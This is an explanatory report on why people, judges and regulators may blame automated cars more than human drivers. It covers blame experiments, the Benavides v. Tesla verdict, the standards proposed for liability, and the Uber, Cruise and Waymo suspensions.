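Harsher judgment of individual crashes seems to explain little of the demand for machines that are four or five times as safe as human drivers. Suppose a fleet's total blame is its number of crashes multiplied by the average blame per crash, with the bottom of the rating scale counted as zero. Machines would then have to be about 1.35 times as safe as humans to offset the largest gap against them, which was in the swerving experiment, and less than 1.2 times as safe to offset any of the others. This estimate is crude because nobody knows whether a rating of 8 means twice as much blame as a 4.

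### Crashes the automated car did not cause

People may hold an automated car's maker responsible even when somebody else caused the crash. According to a summary in PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (PAVE promotes public education about automated vehicles), De Freitas and colleagues found that people who hear about such a crash focus on the fact that the person inside the automated car was not in control. People then imagine that person driving and assume that he or she would have avoided the collision. They conclude that the technology got in the way, and they judge its maker more liable than either a human driver in the same position or the maker of that driver's car. This reaction is more common among people who distrust automated vehicles.

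The assumption that a human driver would have avoided the crash may well be wrong, since plenty of human drivers fail to avoid a car that runs a red light. It is still reasonable to ask whether a human would have avoided it. A regulator who compares the car with a careful and competent driver has to ask much the same question, but can look for evidence such as reaction times and sight lines, while somebody reading the news has to guess.

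These findings also matter when choosing which crashes to count. Counting only the crashes a company's cars caused would omit others for which the public still blames the company, even though it seems fairer. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is closer to how people seem to judge.

### Where the blame goes when nobody is driving

Stojilović and colleagues also asked participants how much they blamed several other parties for the taxi collision. Average blame for the taxi company was 68.4 out of 100 when the car drove itself and 34.8 when a human drove it. Average blame was 65.7 for the self-driving car's manufacturer, 70.9 for its programmer, and 21.1 for the human driver's instructor.

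Although participants blamed the car no more than the human driver, they blamed the company about twice as much when the car drove itself. By the same crude calculation as before, a taxi company that replaced its drivers with machines would need them to be about twice as safe to avoid attracting more blame. The calculation leaves out a further problem for the company, which is that every robotaxi crash counts against the same few firms, while the public spreads its blame for human driving over millions of drivers.

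Participants even blamed the injured driver of the other car slightly more when the taxi drove itself (26.3, compared with 20.9). Stojilović and colleagues suggest that people look for someone other than the car to blame, and may also assume that a self-driving car is unlikely to be at fault.

People may also blame the passengers of a driverless car. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, who held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for a crash than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither group was driving. Public bodies may be blamed less. In the two stories from the first Cardiff experiment that were set in a national park, participants tended to blame the park's management less when a machine was driving.

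### The same bias in a language model

Chu and colleagues also gave their crash stories to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, treating each new chat as a separate participant. GPT-4 showed the same bias as people. For Liu and Du's crash, its average blame was 9.01 for the machine and 8.30 for the human. For the new swerving story, which can't have been in its training data, the averages were 6.72 and 3.80, about twice the gap among human participants. GPT-3.5 blamed the machine more only in the swerving story.

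The models' answers did not always match people's. In crashes that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree, the models often rated the driverless car as less responsible than a human driver, on the grounds that it has no intentions and its developers share the responsibility. People in an earlier study had rated the driverless car as more responsible. Chu and colleagues ran these tests in 2023, and OpenAI has replaced both models several times since, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots people might consult after a crash today.

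### Discrimination by algorithms

The asymmetry can reverse when the harm is unfair treatment. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because its application screener, either an algorithm or a human resources specialist, gave women lower ratings. Average outrage was 61.1 out of 100 when the screener was an algorithm and 73.4 when it was a human.

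Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. The first 240 participants showed no reliable difference, so the researchers recruited several hundred more, which makes a false positive more likely. However, they found the same pattern in five further experiments, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain. They also report that people were less likely to find a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated.

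Bigman later helped to produce a contrary result. Across the four studies in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), which involved 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. It is therefore not settled whether people judge algorithms less harshly than humans for discrimination.

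### Which explanations fit the results

Zhang and colleagues propose that people blame a driver for failing at something they expect that driver to be good at. People expect machines to react quickly and humans to be better at reading a situation. This explains why participants blamed the human more in the bus story, and why they blamed the machine more for a legal manoeuvre only in emergencies. It doesn't explain the results for illegal manoeuvres as well, because participants blamed the machine more for those whether or not there was an emergency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge an illegal action by whether the driver should have done it at all, rather than by how well the driver did it. But that can't fully explain the results, because participants also blamed the machine more for obeying the law.

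De Freitas and colleagues' findings also fit poorly with this explanation. Their participants blamed the machine because they thought a human would have done better, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants supposedly blamed it because it should have done better than a human. Perhaps people simply think of whichever alternative would have prevented the crash. That would explain why a machine is blamed whether it crosses the line or stays put, but not why people would imagine such alternatives more for machines than for humans.

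Liu and Du attribute the asymmetry to emotion. Their participants reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash (7.81 out of 10, compared with 7.04 for the human's), and anger tends to increase blame. The swerving experiment is evidence against this explanation. Its gap in blame was about three times as large, yet participants felt about equally bad about both crashes (7.38 for the machine's and 7.43 for the human's). Stronger feelings may add to the blame in some cases, but people evidently can blame a machine more without them.

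Another possibility is that people judge humans partly by what they intended and machines mostly by what happened. This fits the discrimination experiments of Bigman and colleagues, in which participants saw a human as more prejudiced than a machine, and the first Cardiff experiment, in which participants blamed the machine more than the human only after a collision. In the taxi experiment, learning that the crash was intentional raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car. But in the later Cardiff experiments, the gap in blame between machine and human was no larger after a collision than after a near miss, which is hard to explain if people care more about outcomes when they judge machines.

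General dislike of self-driving cars does not seem to be enough to explain the blame either. In the first Cardiff experiment, people's prior attitudes to the technology strongly predicted how much they trusted the car after a crash but did not predict how much they blamed it.

None of these ideas readily explains why people blame a machine less when a human in the same car has also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues regard the question as open, but note that people generally find a voluntary human action more satisfying as a cause than a physical event, so a human who could have acted may draw attention away from the machine.

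Expected ability explains the widest range of the driving results, and it is the only one of these explanations that correctly predicted when people would blame a lone human driver more than a machine. If it is right, the difference in blame will change as the cars improve. People who come to expect near-perfect driving from robotaxis may blame them more for each crash, even as crashes become rarer.

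### What hypothetical crashes leave out

Participants in these experiments know nobody has been hurt. Awad and colleagues think this matters less when people judge others than when they predict their own behaviour, which is where studies have mostly found that hypothetical answers mislead. But they add that news reports of a real crash contain upsetting details, and that people's reactions also depend on what commentators and community leaders say.

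Vignettes also give participants facts that are in dispute after a real crash. The Cardiff participants knew that the driver had an impeccable record and often knew what would have happened if the car had done something else. In a real case, a company and a victim's lawyers may argue about both for years, and the final decision may be up to a judge, who could reason differently from an online participant.

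It is also unclear what people mean when they rate a car's blame at 7 out of 10. As Awad and colleagues point out, we can say that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes without thinking that it deserves punishment. Some participants may use the word in that sense, while others may have the manufacturer in mind, and a researcher who asks only about the car can't tell the two meanings apart.

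Many of the participants had probably never been in a self-driving car, and familiarity might change their answers. According to the Society for Risk Analysis, Liu and colleagues gave 300 people a ride in a semi-automated car, and the riders afterwards trusted such cars more and had fewer negative feelings about them. People in cities where robotaxis are common may therefore react differently from people who have only read about them.

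Each vignette describes crashes without saying how often they happen, which is the biggest gap for a regulator. Participants aren't told how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Researchers could add that figure and measure how much it reduces blame, which would show whether a good safety record protects a company after a bad crash.

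## Judges, juries and the standard for liability

If judges and juries share online participants' tendency to blame machines too much, their decisions could make a safe machine more expensive to operate than a more dangerous human.

### The same accident before 967 judges

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave short written cases to 967 judges from the United States and Canada, nearly all trial judges. They surveyed the judges at training conferences and estimate that more than 90% of those present took part.

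Each judge imagined presiding, without a jury, over a pedestrian's lawsuit against a taxi company that ran both driverless and human-driven cabs. Light reflecting off a mirrored building had made the road look clear to either the car's sensors or the human driver. The judges were also told that the two kinds of car "have similar accident rates".

In the first experiment, with 531 judges, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. She had a sprained ankle, bruises and cuts. The judges divided responsibility between her and the company, knowing that she would get nothing if they assigned her more than half. On average they put 52% on the company when the cab was driverless and 43% when a human was driving. In the driverless case, 67% of the judges put at least half of the responsibility on the company, compared with 51% in the human case, so the pedestrian was more likely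 to be paid when the cab was driverless.

In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers also varied the human driver's name to suggest different races and sexes:

| Driver | Average responsibility put on the company | Judges who put at least half on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cab | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The judges did not treat Bonnie reliably differently from the machine, and they were more likely to hold the company at least half responsible when Bonnie was driving than when Brad was. So the bias against the machine is real, but it is roughly as large as the difference a driver's first name can make.

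The second experiment, with 436 other judges, tested whether an injury seems worse when a machine causes it. This time the pedestrian was on a crosswalk and the company accepted full liability. He had suffered a concussion and still had a stiff neck, severe headaches and a numb hand. The judges only had to decide how much he should get for pain and suffering, which should depend on the injury and not on who was driving.

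The average award was $330,000 against the driverless cab and $256,000 against the human-driven one, a difference of 29%. The median was $100,000 in both cases, so the gap came from the extremes. When the cab was driverless, 6% of judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% when a human was driving, and slightly more judges awarded a million dollars or more. The difference was still reliable after the influence of the largest awards was reduced. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges thought an injury caused by a machine was more serious, but they inferred this from the awards and did not ask the judges to rate the injury. The judges may instead have wanted to punish the company, or have assumed that a human would have braked at the last moment and hit the man more gently.

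A careless pedestrian was about 1.3 times as likely to recover something from the owner of a driverless cab as from the owner of a human-driven one, and awards were about 1.3 times as large. If both effects of this bias applied to the same cases, the driverless cab would have to be about 1.7 times as safe for the company to pay the same total damages. Where the pedestrian had done nothing wrong, 1.3 times would be enough. These crude estimates are both well below the four or five times that people seemed to want in surveys.

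The experiment has some limits. The judges read about a page of text, heard no arguments from lawyers, and knew nobody would have to pay the award. About a fifth of them left the damages question blank, many because they felt they had too little information. The cause of the accident was sudden and unforeseeable, and Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that the result might change if the driver had had some warning. (In the Cardiff experiments, people tended to blame the human more when there were clear warning signs.) Rachlinski and Wistrich collected the answers between about 2017 and 2021, when few judges could have ridden in a driverless taxi, and they think the bias may fade as the cars become familiar.

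### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known jury verdict about an automated car involved a car that a human was supposed to be supervising. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a set of features that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

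The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out facts that could support either side. McGee told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and he accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and it did not warn him of them or use its emergency brakes. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to its manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one.

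The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Neither test involves comparing how often the product causes harm with how often an average human driver does.

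Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. That could well be true of Autopilot, but it would show only that a car is safer with Autopilot than without it. The plaintiffs were comparing Autopilot with a more restricted version of itself. The Chamber's brief addresses that comparison for only one of the three features, automatic braking. The objection is that a car which brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and risk being hit from behind. This is a fair objection to the braking system, but not to a block that would have kept drivers to the roads named in Tesla's manual.

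In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages, which pay for the harm done, at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict does not require him to pay his share, as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed about 74% of all the money the jury awarded, although the jury found it one-third responsible for the crash.

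Most of the remaining dispute about the amount concerns the punitive part. Tesla says that Florida law caps it at three times the compensatory damages Tesla itself has to pay, and that the US Constitution limits it to no more than those damages. According to Michigan Public (2025), there was also a pre-trial agreement on a three-to-one limit, which the plaintiffs' side understood as three times all the compensatory damages. On that reading the limit would be $387 million and the award would stand. If the compensatory damages stay as they are, the possible results are roughly these:

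| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three times all compensatory damages | $200 million, as awarded | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages allowed | $0 | $43 million |

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

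It is hard to say how much blame asymmetry contributed to the verdict. The split of responsibility fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people tend to blame the human more when a human and a machine share control of a car, although a $243 million award is far from the leniency towards manufacturers that they feared. But in awarding punitive damages, the jury was judging the company as well as the machine. Tesla complains that jurors heard a great deal about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and the company's handling of the crash data. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the crash data, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

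One verdict is also a poor guide to what juries generally do. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander. Many cases never reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

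### Radiologists judged against their software

When a radiologist uses AI to help read a scan, a court may have to judge the radiologist by comparison with the AI. In a randomised experiment in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

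The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but missing a bleed that an AI has just flagged seems worse than missing one that is hard to see. This reaction is partly reasonable, because the AI's finding is evidence that the bleed was visible and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But an AI that flagged every scan would also have flagged this one, so jurors need to know how often the AI raises false alarms.

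When some participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for ignoring a correct one fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. That removed the whole disadvantage of having disagreed with the AI. Yet a flagged scan still had an even chance of showing a brain bleed, which seems like a strong reason to look very carefully. The participants may have taken the 50% figure to mean that the AI was useless, although it could be a good result for a rare and dangerous condition.

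Disclosing the AI's error rate also helped radiologists who had agreed with the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. If those all-clears are seldom wrong, a bleed the AI missed was probably hard to spot.

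*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the same team with 282 participants, varied how the radiologist had worked. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, although the mistake was the same. A hospital could therefore lower its legal risk by requiring radiologists to read scans twice, even if this catches no more disease.

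Participants in both studies read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and have to agree on a verdict. The effect of the error rates still suggests that telling jurors about them could be a remedy, but nobody has tested this on car crashes. Rachlinski and Wistrich told all their judges that the two kinds of cab were equally safe, so their experiment can't show how judges would treat a driverless cab they knew was five times as safe.

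### A fleet's average or a driver's conduct

Courts will also have to decide what a driverless car's maker must prove to avoid liability. Two of the proposed answers amount to safety thresholds, and they can give opposite results for the same crash.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, made one of these proposals in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). As other scholars usually summarise it, a court should not find a driverless car defective in design if the maker showed, through testing before sale, that it was at least twice as safe as human-driven cars overall. The protection covers crashes in which the system worked as designed, so a maker would still be liable for a car that malfunctioned.

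The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have defended a rival proposal, which treats the computer as a driver. If a reasonable human driver would have avoided the crash, the computer was negligent and its maker must pay. This reasonable driver resembles the "careful and competent" driver of British law, and the car's record in other crashes does not matter.

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a fleet of driverless cars has 0.8, which makes the fleet five times as safe. Over 100 million miles, the fleet has 80 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 400. In 70 of the 80, somebody else runs a red light or hits the driverless car from behind, and no reasonable driver could have prevented the collision. In the other ten, the driverless car hits a road worker in broad daylight because its software does not make it stop for a person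 holding a stop sign.

The car easily passes Geistfeld's test, since 200 crashes would have been few enough, and none of the ten workers can win a claim that the design was defective. But it fails the reasonable-driver test in all ten cases, because any attentive human would have stopped. Under that test, the company has to compensate every worker.

Although this car is safe on average, it may be more dangerous to the road workers than a human driver. Geistfeld's test also gives the company no legal reason to fix the fault once the car has passed. But under the test, companies know before launch what they have to achieve, and they are protected from lawsuits that might drive a car off the market even though it would prevent 320 of every 400 injury crashes.

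Lawsuits seem less likely to drive safe cars off the market if judges apply a reasonable-driver test evenly. If careless driving caused half of the 400 human crashes, human drivers and their insurers would have owed compensation for 200 of them, while the company owes it for ten. But the company pays for all ten, whereas a carmaker today pays for very few of the 200. For this reason, Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect manufacturers to bear a larger share of crash costs, and perhaps to pay more in total, even though there will be fewer crashes.

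Marchant and Bazzi also warn of a standard stricter than either proposal. Driverless cars have sensors that work in the dark and can look in every direction, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. Marchant and Bazzi describe a motorcyclist who collided with a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco in 2017. The police attributed the accident solely to the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled, and his lawyer called the result satisfactory. The reasonable-driver test would protect companies from many such claims, but it might protect them too well. A company whose car detected a pedestrian on a dark road and failed to brake would escape liability if no human could have seen her.

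Geistfeld's test is hard to apply because a maker has to prove the car's safety before selling it. By Waymo's benchmark, a car twice as safe as average human drivers would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. If a car's true rate is *r* per million miles, its chance of driving *n* million miles without an injury crash is e^(−*rn*). With *r* at 1.9, that chance falls to 5% at about 1.6 million miles, more than 30 times the 50,000 that California requires in each phase of testing. Even a car five times as safe as humans would complete that distance without an injury crash only about 30% of the time, so its maker would probably need a longer test that allowed for a few such crashes.

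The reasonable-driver test doesn't require crash-rate statistics, but it depends on the judge or jury treating the machine as they would a human. In Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment, judges put more responsibility on the machine than on the human driver, even though the same flash of light had fooled both. A threshold based on crash rates would leave less room for that reaction.

Lawmakers could have regulators use a fleet's average safety to decide whether the cars may operate, and have courts use the reasonable-driver test to decide who gets compensation. The cars in the example would then stay on the road, and the company would have to pay each injured worker until it fixed the software.

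## Three withdrawals from the road: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Regulators can take self-driving cars off the road, whereas a lawsuit over an injury usually ends in a payment. American authorities did this to Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and, on freeways only, Waymo in 2026. Each decision could have been an overreaction to a machine's mistake, which the blame experiments give some reason to expect. It could also have been a sensible response to a problem not reflected in crash totals, such as a company hiding facts or a fault shared by every car in a fleet.

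### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to supervise it. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds:

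| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing its classification, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross its path |
| 1.2 | Recognised the danger, and began a one-second pause meant to stop the car braking for false alarms |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

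The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

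Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. Tempe police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if she had been watching the road. But Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers seldom checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

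Uber stopped its tests the next day. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing on public roads. He wrote that he expected companies to put public safety first, and that the crash was "an unquestionable failure" to do so. He did not refer to a crash rate or technical standard, and the state had hardly any he could have used.

American drivers killed more than 6,000 pedestrians that year, and no governor banned a group of them from the road for it. But Uber's cars had driven only about 3 million miles by then. Human drivers in the United States were having about 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly as they were would have had about a 3% chance of a death in that distance. One death was therefore some evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous than average drivers, even with a human supervising.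 (It is weaker than it looks. Several companies were testing, and the chance that at least one of them would have an early death was higher than 3%.)

Ducey acted after seeing a video of the crash, long before anyone published the cause. His decision looks better given the NTSB's findings, because the software's failure to account for jaywalkers was not limited to one car or one inattentive supervisor.

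In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez, the car's supervisor, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Any motorist who killed someone while watching television could expect similar charges, but Vasquez's employer paid her to sit alone for hours watching a car that nearly always drove itself properly. As in Awad and colleagues' experiments on shared driving, the blame fell mainly on the human.

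### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, then stopped.

The car then moved again because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph and stopped with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

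The next day, Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles and played a video of the crash. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording, but the department said it had seen nothing after the car's first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired, found that internet trouble had probably interrupted the video, and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. The firm did not conclude that they meant to deceive the department. It described managers preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for a crash the Nissan's driver had started. If that is right, Cruise's fear of being unfairly blamed for the initial crash led it to omit the dragging, which was its own car's fault.

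On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its reasons included that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It let Cruise keep testing with a human at the wheel.

The department knew on October 3 that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, but it did not suspend Cruise's permits then. It received the full video on October 13 and suspended them eleven days later. The timing suggests that the collision, which a human driver had started, was not enough on its own to prompt the suspension.

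It is harder to tell whether the dragging alone would have been enough to take Cruise's cars off the road if the company had described it at once. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November and estimated that, without a fix, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the benchmark Waymo uses for Atlanta, average human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4 million miles. The defect alone would therefore have added serious-injury crashes at 4% to 43% of the human rate, and a fleet with few other serious crashes could have had the defect and still been safer than average drivers. A regulator who looked only at average harm could have left the cars on the road while Cruise fixed the software.

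But that reasoning depends on Cruise's own estimate, and the department had just found that it could not rely on what Cruise told it. A regulator sees a few minutes of video that the company chooses and some reports that the company writes. If the company leaves out the worst part of a crash, its other figures become less credible, including those that make its cars look safe. This is a good reason to suspend a permit even when the known defect is rare.

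Cruise's penalties for the omissions came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the business. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride-hailing and robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise's driverless taxis had never returned to service. The California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

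The law would have been harsh on a human who behaved like the Cruise car. California requires a driver involved in an injury crash to stop and help, and one who knowingly leaves the scene after a permanent, serious injury can go to prison for up to four years. A driver who moved 20 feet to clear the lane, unaware of the person underneath, would have a much better defence. But no court would take away the licences of 950 other people, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

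### Waymo on the freeways, April to November 2026

Waymo's cars had been entering construction zones for seven months before California acted. The company described the early events in a filing to the federal regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

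On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to SFist (2026), Waymo told the public only that it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings" and cited no particular incident.

The recall filing in June disclosed much more. It covered 3,871 driving systems, every one that could drive on freeways without a human, and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The software sometimes did not recognise a construction zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard and drove into the closed lane.

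This second failure shows how hard it is to write a rule for such cars. The California DMV's 2026 regulations require a company to certify that it designed its system to obey traffic law except when breaking it is "necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or on the road. A car that enters a closed lane to escape a worse danger could be using that exception properly, but Waymo's cars were misjudging which danger was worse.

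When NHTSA received the first version of the filing on June 17, Waymo had promised a remedy but not yet delivered it. By June 29 every affected car had new software, which was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car down if it might be inside one. According to the filing, Waymo first returned to freeways on June 25. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return at the end of July, and other news outlets also date it to then.

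The new software did not end the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. The June software had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped here.

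On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for testing and one for carrying passengers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the order became public on November 17, when the department emailed a statement to reporters. The department based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. According to KQED, a spokesperson said that the traffic break also contributed to the order, and that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18. The department did not say who had imposed those restrictions, and the recall filing mentions only Waymo's own committee.

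The department had gained a more precise power since the Cruise case. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that it could limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, when public safety requires it. Waymo therefore lost access to freeways but could still use surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week across all its cities. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, where California has no authority, and kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

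Before its robotaxis can return to California freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has not published a required number of miles or a maximum error rate, and Potter reports that it has given no timeline.

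California arguably overreacted. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but the department's statement gives no figure for how often. Passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may hire a human driver instead, which could be more dangerous, judging by Waymo's crash record on surface streets. The June software may also have partly worked. The recall filing lists entries on three days in just over five weeks before the update, while the department cites entries on one day in the three months or so after freeway service resumed. But four days are too few to show a real improvement, and a useful comparison would also need the number of freeway miles Waymo drove in each period.

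The case for the restriction seems stronger. Three entries without an injury are very weak evidence that entering a construction zone is safe. If each entry had a 20% chance of injuring a worker, all three would pass without injury about half the time. The department would have had to leave road workers exposed for much longer to learn the real risk from injuries. Waymo had also made two rounds of fixes, in April and June, and its cars had driven into roadworks again after both. The November entries may have had a new cause, but that would not be very reassuring either.

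The reason for this decision is a repeated fault in software that the whole fleet shares. In its statement, the department does not accuse Waymo of hiding anything, so the Cruise precedent does not explain the decision.

### Whether a fleet counts as one driver

A human who drove into a closed lane in California would usually get a ticket. Most moving violations add one point to a driver's record, and the state can suspend a driver's licence after four points in a year. Between May 18 and November 6, Waymo's cars entered California construction zones ten times and tried to pass a traffic break once. At one point each, that would put 11 points on Waymo's record in under six months if the whole fleet counted as one driver, but if each car counted separately, hardly any would have more than one point and all could keep driving.

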